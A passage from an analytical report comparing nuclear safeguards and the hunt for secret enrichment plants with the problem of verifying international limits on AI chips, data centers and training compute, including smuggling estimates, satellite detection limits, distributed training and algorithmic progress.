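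In a restricted report of November 13, 2026, the agency said it still could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium are also unaccounted for. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency also does not know the exact location of one declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit that plant on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. Grossi said a year later that there was a "widespread impression" that the highly enriched uranium was still nearby.

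After years of accounting, the agency can state to a tenth of a kilogram how much uranium it has lost track of, but not whether it is in a tunnel, under rubble or in a new plant. Even if Iran readmitted inspectors, they might find some missing. About 42 kilograms, less than a tenth of the stock, contain a significant quantity of uranium-235, and inspectors might be unable to tell whether Iran had hidden that much or the bombing had scattered it.

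Iran's stated reasons for refusing access resemble Iraq's in the 1990s. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. After the United States offered $20 million for information about the program, Iran said the reward might tempt inspectors to spy. Whatever Iran's other motives, a state could raise the same objection to a register listing the address of every large stock of AI chips.

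### From lithography machine to server

Manufacturers make an AI chip by using light to print fine patterns on a disc of silicon. The most advanced patterns require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Nvidia and Google design chips but have other companies make them, mostly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced chipmaking, according to the research organization Epoch AI.

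The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon, a form of advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies processor fabrication, memory and packaging as the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production. TSMC fabricates the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before. An inspector at TSMC could therefore count the coming supply roughly four months ahead.

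AI chips are easiest to count at the factory, because the number of companies handling them grows quickly after packaging. Firms such as Supermicro and Dell build the chips into servers, often sell them through distributors, and deliver them to cloud companies, governments and other customers around the world. The chips are hardest to track once these customers have them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes basing an agreement on the early part of this chain. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a monitored building, and governments would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient today because so few factories are involved that governments could stop production altogether if tracking failed. Like the 1946 panel, they treat anything outside the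 system as a violation.

Koopmanschap and Barten show that the AI chip supply chain is narrow enough to control, but not that rivals could control it together. They leave out commercial and legal obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Most of the chokepoints are in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, so for now China would be relying on a system run largely by its rival and its rival's partners.

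### A stock of twenty million

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures for existing chips from Epoch AI. They report a world stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming companies. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

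These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. *Weekly*, from the newsletter chipbriefing, quotes a similar New York Times figure for Chinese companies, 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

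H100-equivalents measure computing power, so an inspector has to calculate them from a count of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does this by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. The cloud company CoreWeave had about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 852,000 H100s. Nuclear inspectors similarly record both the weight and the enrichment of uranium, because a kilogram may contain 7 grams of uranium-235 or 900. A chip register would likewise need to record each chip's model as well as its serial number.

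The count also comes entirely from paperwork. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes estimating sales from the chip companies' revenue and prices, then dividing them among buyers using financial reports, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. Epoch AI can sometimes check the result against independent evidence. For example, its estimate of CoreWeave's chips implied rental income of about $4.9 billion in 2025, and the company reported $5.1 billion. But nuclear accounting detects losses by comparing records with a physical inventory, and nobody has made such an inventory of the chips.

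The records also leave out much that an inspector would want to know. They show who owns the chips but not where the chips are or who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of the chips they use. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15 percent of the stock. At the end of 2025, Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory that the records don't assign to any owner.

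One percent of the stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000, enough for twenty clusters of 10,000. At 40 percent of peak speed, each cluster could perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about a month. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more compute than this poses a systemic risk. The strictest of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s. One percent of the stock is enough for more than 12,000 groups of that size.

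Today's errors are larger than 1 percent. In April, Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated its total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent (*Changelog*, 2026). Most of the ranges for individual chips and periods in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

Chips, like fuel assemblies, are separate objects, so they can be counted without measurement error, unlike plutonium in a reprocessing plant. If a company has secretly sold 1 percent of its declared chips, an inspector who looks for 300 of the declared serial numbers, chosen at random, has a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> = 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Better records and spot checks could therefore reduce the error on declared chips far below 1 percent, but they would not reveal undeclared chips.

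### Uranium and chips compared

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Roughly 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium worldwide, mostly in nuclear-armed states | About 20 million H100-equivalents, and growing quickly |
| Radiation | Neutrons and gamma rays, though shielding can hide them, especially those from uranium | None; a chip gives off heat only while it is running |
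| Civilian demand | Large for low-enriched reactor fuel, small for material that could go straight into a bomb | Very large, and for the same chips that train the most capable models |
| Lifespan | Half of it decays in 24,000 years (plutonium-239) or 700 million years (uranium-235) | Several years in service, though experts disagree about how many |
| Replacement | Owners can store it for generations | Owners must keep buying new chips |
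| Domestic production | Many industrial countries could learn to enrich uranium | Very few can make advanced chips, but China is one of them |

The best argument for controlling chips is that they have a short life. A state that hid a tonne of plutonium in 1970 would still have nearly all of it. If a tenth of a hidden stock of chips failed each year, only half would still work after six and a half years, and those would fall behind newer chips, which do more work for the same electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if inspectors tracked all new production, they would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. A state would gradually lose the use of any chips it had already hidden. This assumes that the surviving chips do not become more dangerous in the meantime, but better algorithms could make them so.

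Civilian demand makes a register of AI chips much more burdensome than nuclear accounting. A country can run nuclear power stations without handling highly enriched uranium, so governments can treat an unexplained stock of it as a warning sign, but large orders for AI chips are routine. Concentrated ownership reduces the burden. According to Epoch AI, five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so their declarations would cover most of the stock. However, a cheater would be more likely to use chips held by others.

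Customs officers can scan containers for radiation, but to find chips they have to open the boxes or notice that the paperwork is wrong.

### Chips smuggled into China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions were meant to slow Chinese AI development, not to verify an agreement, but they have also tested how well governments and companies can track chips after a sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world stock and about a third of China's computing power, and would be enough for 66 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

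Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing outside China, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get a median of 530,000. It also estimated how many sellers were active on the Chinese gray market and how much each sold, which gave 700,000.

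Two of the clues resemble a nuclear material balance. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, although this is unproven and Epoch AI allows that none may have. Customs records also disagree, with China reporting $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 and Malaysia reporting only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

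The estimate depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's median assumption is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Without adjusting for false allegations, the 282,000 known cases would imply a total of about 350,000 if investigators had found 80 percent of the smuggling, and 2.8 million if they had found 10 percent. The two approaches are also not fully independent, because some of the same chips may appear in both.

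An earlier, similarly wide estimate by CNAS (2025) put smuggled chips at between 1 and 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from this work, so the broad agreement between the two estimates is only modest support. Still, even the low end of Epoch AI's range exceeds 1 percent of the world stock.

Even if a third of China's chips were smuggled, the Chinese government could presumably find out who has many of them, since reselling restricted chips is legal inside China. If it joined an agreement, it could declare them, but the United States would have no sales records to check the declaration against. Chinese companies would also have little reason to come forward if doing so exposed their suppliers to prosecution, so an amnesty for smuggled chips might be necessary at the start.

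### Export controls and China's own chips

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states access to civilian nuclear technology if they accepted inspections. American chip controls have mostly offered China no such bargain, and the rules have changed often. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, and Beijing then limited imports itself. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that on December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced plans to allow sales of the more powerful H200. Open sales reduce a country's need to smuggle chips and give the seller a record of each sale, but they also give the buyer more computing power, which the controls were meant to prevent.

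Refusing to sell chips also encourages a rival to make its own. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, shipped about 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. But Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, partly because official Nvidia sales had stopped. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

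Inspectors in Taiwan and South Korea would not see chips made in Chinese factories. They would need access to those factories, and only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include inspections of chip plants. Chinese production is still small enough that miscounting it would matter less than the uncertainty about smuggling. That could change within the life of an agreement, and China would then have an unobserved source of new chips to replace those that wore out.

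### Registers and location checks

Seven of the eight proposals call for a register of where chips are. The factory would enter each chip when it was made, and owners would report every sale, move and retirement. The register would work only if someone could check the entries. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that export controls presuppose an ability to verify where chips go after a sale and who uses them, but do not provide it.

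One way to check is to ask the chip. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels through optical fiber faster than about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 kilometers per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2.

A chip in southern Malaysia could reply to a server in Singapore within a millisecond or two. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key or moving the chip. Using several servers can narrow the area further. The method can usually identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

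By late 2026, checking chips' locations was technically possible but far from a working system for a treaty. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory for exported chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed location software that customers could choose to install. Smugglers would not install it, and owners of the millions of chips already sold might refuse the update their chips would need. Rivals would also have to agree on who ran the servers and let some operate on or near their own territory.

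Ansari argues that hardware checks should aim to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible, which is also the purpose of the IAEA's seals. Location checks would therefore need a rule for chips that do not respond. A chip may have failed, its owner may have unplugged it, or someone may have moved it to a building with no outside connection. If a chip fails to respond for a long time, inspectors could treat this as a possible violation and ask to see it. If the owner could not produce the chip, inspectors would know its serial number and when it last responded, but would still have to find it.

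## Finding secret enrichment plants and secret data centers

Serial numbers and inventories help only with things that an owner has declared. A state that wants to cheat can build a plant without declaring it. Iraq, Iran and Syria all did this with nuclear plants, and how outsiders found them is the closest thing to a test of whether a rival could find a secret data center.

### Four nuclear projects

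| Project | Secret work began | Became known | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment program | About 1982 | Mid-1991 | A lost war, a defector and inspectors |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | August 2002 | An exile group |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | About 2006 (Iran says 2007) | September 2009 | Western intelligence |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | About 2001 | Early 2007, to Israel | Photographs from inside the building |

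Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. IAEA inspectors usually came twice a year to the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and found the declared fuel in place. Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings there, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Their main method used magnets to bend a beam of uranium, so the lighter atoms curved more sharply and landed in a separate collector. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then dropped it as wasteful, and few Western analysts expected anyone to revive it.

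American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study for the US Air Force, reports that inspectors eventually found more than 20. After the war, a defector described the magnets Iraq used to enrich uranium, in a program that had gone unseen for about nine years. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

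At Natanz, Iran dug two underground halls with room for some 50,000 centrifuges. An exile opposition group made the site public in Washington after about two years of construction. Analysts still dispute where the group got its information, and American intelligence was apparently already watching the site. The centrifuge research behind the plant had begun in 1985. The plant was not clearly a violation, because Iran's agreement with the IAEA required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material.

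Iran's Fordow enrichment plant lies inside a mountain near Qom. Western governments had followed the project for several years when Iran, apparently aware that they knew, wrote to the IAEA about it in September 2009. The American, French and British leaders announced the site a few days later. Iran had planned it for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for a bomb.

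American analysts noticed the building at Al Kibar on satellite images in 2005 but could not tell what it was, because Syria had disguised its shape. Israel obtained photographs of the reactor inside about six years after the project began, and bombed it in September 2007.

Defectors, exiles and foreign intelligence services exposed these projects, not routine accounting. Satellite images helped most once somebody knew what to look for. These cases can't show how often detection succeeds, because they don't include projects that were never found. In three cases, late discovery was still soon enough, because Natanz and Fordow were not yet enriching uranium when they became public and the Syrian reactor had not started. A data center may leave less time. Elon Musk's company xAI said it took 122 days to build the first stage of its Colossus site, with 100,000 chips, in a disused factory in Memphis.

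### Wider access and cotton swabs

After the Iraqi discoveries, the IAEA's board asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. Iran accepted this in 2003 and renounced it in 2007, so it could claim it had no duty to declare Fordow earlier.

The larger reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement to a state's agreement with the agency. A state that adopts it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors may visit any building on a declared nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. They may also ask to visit other places to resolve a question. About 140 states have a protocol in force. Syria had none when it built its reactor, and Iran applied one only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021.

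Inspectors also began taking environmental samples. They wipe a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for uranium particles too small to see. A particle a thousandth of a millimeter across contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms, enough to measure what share is uranium-235. If the share is far above the natural 0.7 percent, someone has enriched uranium there or brought in equipment from a place where someone did.

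In 2003 Iran delayed inspectors' sampling at a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company, until it had renovated the building. The samples still contained enriched uranium, and Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there. Inspectors also found particles of processed uranium at Al Kibar in 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Chips leave no such residue, so inspectors who reached an emptied data center might find heavy power cables and cooling pipes, but nothing that identified the chips or the models trained on them.

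Sampling requires inspectors to know where to go. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the IAEA compares what each state reports with what inspectors collect and what comes from open sources and other governments. A database gathers news reports, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Krawec assessed 24 of the agency's tools and rates a similar public database for AI among the most feasible, because researchers could build one without any government's consent. Krawec rates a compulsory inventory of each data center's hardware much lower, because it would need an international body with the power to demand it.

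### Signs of a large data center

A large AI data center is in some ways easier to see than an enrichment plant. Centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity that older gaseous diffusion plants needed for the same enrichment, so a small centrifuge plant gives off little heat. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes the visual signs of nuclear weapons work as subtle, deliberately obscured and different from site to site. Data centers look more alike, and nearly all the electricity their chips use turns into heat that the owner has to remove.

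Epoch AI identifies data centers by their combination of cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show when builders clear the land and put on roofs. In the United States, permits for diesel generators often give their number and size.

Thermal images can help show whether a site is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because a data center's chips run constantly. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, published one detailed enough to show working cooling systems and substations at a Texas data center used for bitcoin mining. Thermal images don't show what the computers are computing, however, and *Mechanisms to Verify International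 Agreements About AI Development* doubts that satellites can tell AI data centers from others.

Deliveries and staff also leave traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes asking the suppliers of other specialized components, who might know of a data center that the chip records missed. But a few dozen trucks could deliver 10,000 H100s, which weigh about 160 tonnes in eight-chip servers. Employees can become informants, although a small site employs few people.

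### What Epoch AI has located

In November 2026 Epoch AI's catalog covered 96 data centers, whose computing equipment could together draw 15.1 gigawatts. The largest by power, at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon houses chips for Anthropic, could draw 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Colossus 2 in Memphis could draw only 946 megawatts, but its chips do more work per watt, so it had more computing power, equal to 1.1 million H100s compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle.

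Epoch AI often estimates a site's power from its cooling. At a Google data center in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and measured the fans at 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method depends on recognizing the equipment. When researchers mistook air-cooled units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts. And some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

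Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 paper took its figure for the catalog's coverage, 15 percent of the world's AI chips, from a 2025 version that was already out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the coverage at 44 percent in September, and Epoch AI's December 3 estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. In little more than a year, a small research organization had roughly tripled the share of chips it could locate, mostly from public evidence.

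Much of the rest is probably not hidden. The catalog mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI says it can miss many sites smaller than 100 megawatts. China is a bigger gap. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version were Chinese, while Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024. Some may be small and others may never open, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But an American government checking a treaty would care most about China, where the local permits that make American sites easy to study are harder to obtain. It would have its own informants and better satellites than Epoch AI, but it would also face owners who, unlike most of those in the catalog, had a reason to hide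 their sites.

### The ten-megawatt floor

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, studied how small a data center can be and still be recognized in satellite images. He built a program to classify images by whether they show a data center, and tested it on sites of known power capacity. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

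Koopmanschap and Barten cite this as the point where satellites may begin to fail. Four misses are limited evidence, and the largest was only 3.2 megawatts, so Clymer's results don't show what happens between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. A good hit rate would also be of limited use if the program raised many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms, and someone would have to rule out each one.

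Cooling is a physical reason to expect a limit in this range, however. Cooling towers become economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, and few buildings that small have cooling towers, so an array of towers stands out. At 1 megawatt, the owner can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. At 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, the data center fits into a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

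Electricity records have a similar weakness, because paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw roughly the same power day and night, as data centers do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An observer would also need the electricity company's cooperation, and a site with its own generators might not appear in the company's records.

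How much the detection floor matters depends on what an agreement forbids. A 10-megawatt site at the floor, with 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed, would perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a strict ceiling on training, one at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, one at 10<sup>25</sup> and two at 10<sup>27</sup>. The site would reach 10<sup>24</sup> in three days and 10<sup>25</sup> in about a month, but would need eight years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. Satellites might therefore be good enough to enforce a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> but nearly useless for enforcing one of 10<sup>24</sup>. As chips improve, a site can also do more computing with the same power. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, 10 megawatts would power almost 12,000 H100-equivalents.

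### Three tasks for a treaty

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a limit on AI hardware into three tasks.

| Task | Main methods | Effect of smaller facilities becoming dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Keep monitored chips compliant | Inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, repeats of declared training work | More sites to monitor, at greater cost |
| Bring new chips under control | Tracking from the factory to a monitored building | Tracking still works, though secret chip factories may eventually become feasible |
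| Find hidden chips | Satellites, electricity records, sales records, informants | Physical signs fade and more buildings become suspects |

They argue that the third task, finding hidden sites, fails first. In the other two, inspectors start with a chip or a factory they know about, and as a last resort governments can shut down the data center or the factory, which they can't do if nobody has identified the building. A secret chip factory would also be larger than the smallest data center that mattered under the same limit, so searching for data centers would become hopeless before searching for factories did. Yet two of the eight proposals contain no measures for finding hidden sites.

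Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their floor rests on a single piece of open research, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that they assumed no deliberate concealment. If a state tried to hide a site, nobody could confidently rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten think the upper end would be hard to hide. Production records give only a loose upper limit, because around a million chips might remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search for their owners.

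The nuclear cases give some reason to think the third task is less hopeless than the satellite results suggest. American analysts could see the building at Al Kibar but recognized it as a reactor only after they received photographs from inside. An informant could expose a data center of any size. Even a small team might be discovered, because few researchers can train advanced models and their colleagues may notice when they disappear from public work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists monitoring researchers' employment as one method. But informants come forward unpredictably, so a government cannot promise its parliament that one will appear within a month.

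### Training spread over many sites

A state could also divide one training run among many data centers, each too small to attract attention. Ordinary training makes this hard because groups of chips process different text and must average their changes to the weights after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, with each change sent as a 32-bit number, each group must send about 40 gigabytes per step, which takes more than five minutes on a connection of one gigabit a second. Links inside a data center are hundreds of times faster.

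In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. Clark (2025) reports that a later DeepMind method needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. He points out that a lot of AI policy assumes governments can control AI development by monitoring large data centers, an assumption this kind of training undermines.

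The start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers across three continents. The sites exchanged results every 100 steps and shortened each number from 32 bits to 8, which together cut traffic by a factor of 400. The chips spent 96 percent of the time computing when all the sites were in the United States and 83 percent when they were spread across the three continents.

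Waiting slows training, and the copies also diverge between exchanges, so averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Google researchers found in 2025 that this loss grows with the number of copies but shrinks as the model gets larger, so it may not be a safeguard against the biggest training runs.

Public projects of this kind are still small. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so INTELLECT-1, which processed a trillion tokens, used about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Participants finished training Covenant-72B over the internet in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and processed about 1.1 trillion tokens, so it used roughly 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is half the lowest ceiling among the eight proposals and a twentieth of the next lowest.

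Large companies have split much bigger training runs among a few big data centers with fast private connections, as Google did for Gemini Ultra in 2023 and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Those sites are large enough for satellites to find. There is no well-known case of a frontier model trained on dozens of small sites. Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread out, because sites can generate and score answers separately and need new weights only occasionally. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025.

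Memory requirements would not force a state to train at large sites. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, so training a model with a trillion parameters takes 16 terabytes, which 200 H100s can hold. A site with enough memory for the whole model and its working data could still draw far less than 10 megawatts.

But each additional site raises the chance of being caught. To reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed, a state would need about 290,000 H100s. If the chips computed only 83 percent of the time, as in INTELLECT-1, it would need about 350,000, or 35 sites of 10,000. If an informant, a supplier or an accident had a one in ten chance of exposing each site, independently of the others, the chance of at least one being exposed would be 1 − 0.9<sup>35</sup>, or about 97 percent. In reality the chances would not be independent, since one defector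 might know about every site and one careful security service might protect them all.

Under a ceiling of 10<sup>25</sup>, the state would not need to take that risk, because about 2,900 H100s at a single site below the floor could pass the ceiling in 100 days. Spreading out is most useful for breaking a high ceiling, so an agreement with a high ceiling has to define what counts as one facility. Epoch AI usually treats buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. A treaty with that rule would count 35 linked sites in different cities as 35 separate small facilities, so it would also need to limit the total computing power a single training run may use.

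## How algorithmic progress weakens limits on compute

A limit on training compute restrains capability only while a dangerous model needs more compute than the limit allows. Developers keep finding ways to need less. They improve a model's design, the way training adjusts its weights, and the text it learns from. If methods improve at a steady rate, the compute that a fixed capability needs after t years is

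C(t) = C₀ / g<sup>t</sup>,

where C₀ is the compute it needs today and g is the factor by which the requirement falls each year.

The biggest publicly estimated training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably recognize, performs 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second at 40 percent of peak speed and would need about four years for a run that size. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, the same capability needs a ninth of the compute after two years, and the site can train it in about 160 days with the same chips and power draw. If g is 6, it needs a thirty-sixth of the compute, and training takes 40 days.

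*From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats better algorithms as equivalent to a larger stock of hardware. This weakens the hope that hidden chips will stop mattering as they wear out. If a tenth of a hidden stock fails each year but better algorithms triple the usefulness of the remaining chips (g = 3), the stock still becomes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 times as useful every year.

A new method may be a few lines of code or a better way of choosing training text. Whoever discovers it can test it on ordinary research computers, keep it secret, and then use it in a training run that stays within every limit. Inspectors would find the declared number of chips performing the declared number of operations. Daley distinguishes this from hiding a cluster or splitting a run among several companies, because the run complies with the threshold but can still produce what the threshold was meant to prevent.

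### Bomb designs and their minimum of material

Nuclear weapons designers also made their improvements in secret. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the American government has since declassified the statement that 4 kilograms can be enough. Later weapons released far more energy per kilogram. But a piece of plutonium that is too small loses too many neutrons through its surface to sustain a chain reaction. Better design can lower the minimum amount only to a limited extent, and no designer has found a way to make a nuclear bomb without fissile material.

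The International Atomic Energy Agency has therefore been able to keep its significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kilograms for decades. Critics consider it too high, since 4 kilograms can make a bomb, but that is an error of only a factor of two. If g is 3, a compute threshold becomes wrong by that much in less than eight months.

A dangerous AI model presumably also requires some minimum amount of compute, but nobody knows how much. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses the possibility that a single consumer graphics chip might one day be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Limits on compute would then probably be unworkable.

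### Estimates of the yearly gain

Researchers have to infer g from released models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) does this with a statistical formula that separates the effect of better methods from the effects of larger models and more training text. It finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 3. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the 2024 estimate, acknowledges that this assumption is false and cites a criticism that progress might be up to nine times slower.

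Another difficulty is that models soon reach the top score on any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared smaller and larger models that the same developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6.

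A small change in k has a large effect on this result. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, they got about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has studied how quickly the compute needed to match existing AI capabilities falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a series of scores on an index of AI capability and, for each score, fits a line through the models that set successive records for reaching it with the least compute. A weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 60 per year, while the median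 implies a factor of 16.

Some of these lines rest on only two or three models. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* lists factors from 2 to almost 30,000. In the comments, a critic argued that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. When the researcher left them out, the estimate fell from 60 to 44 and the median did not change. The critic withdrew the objection but still thought the method exaggerated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. The critic's own forecast for one capability level still implied a factor of about 13 over the following year.

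The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is much lower, at about 2.5. It is a weighted average of four earlier results. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the compute needed to run a model that reaches a given score, inferred from the prices of open models. The rest is divided equally among the 2024 language-model estimate, one for image recognition, and one that counts only improvements that help equally at every scale. That last estimate is a gain of only about 9 percent a year. Tadepalli's figure therefore combines different quantities and is only partly a measure of training.

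| Estimate | Basis | Yearly factor g |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, main training run only | About 3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores | About 6 (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Least compute used to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60; the researcher expects 20 (2 to 200) |
| Epoch AI | The author's judgment of the evidence | About 10 (2 to 50) |
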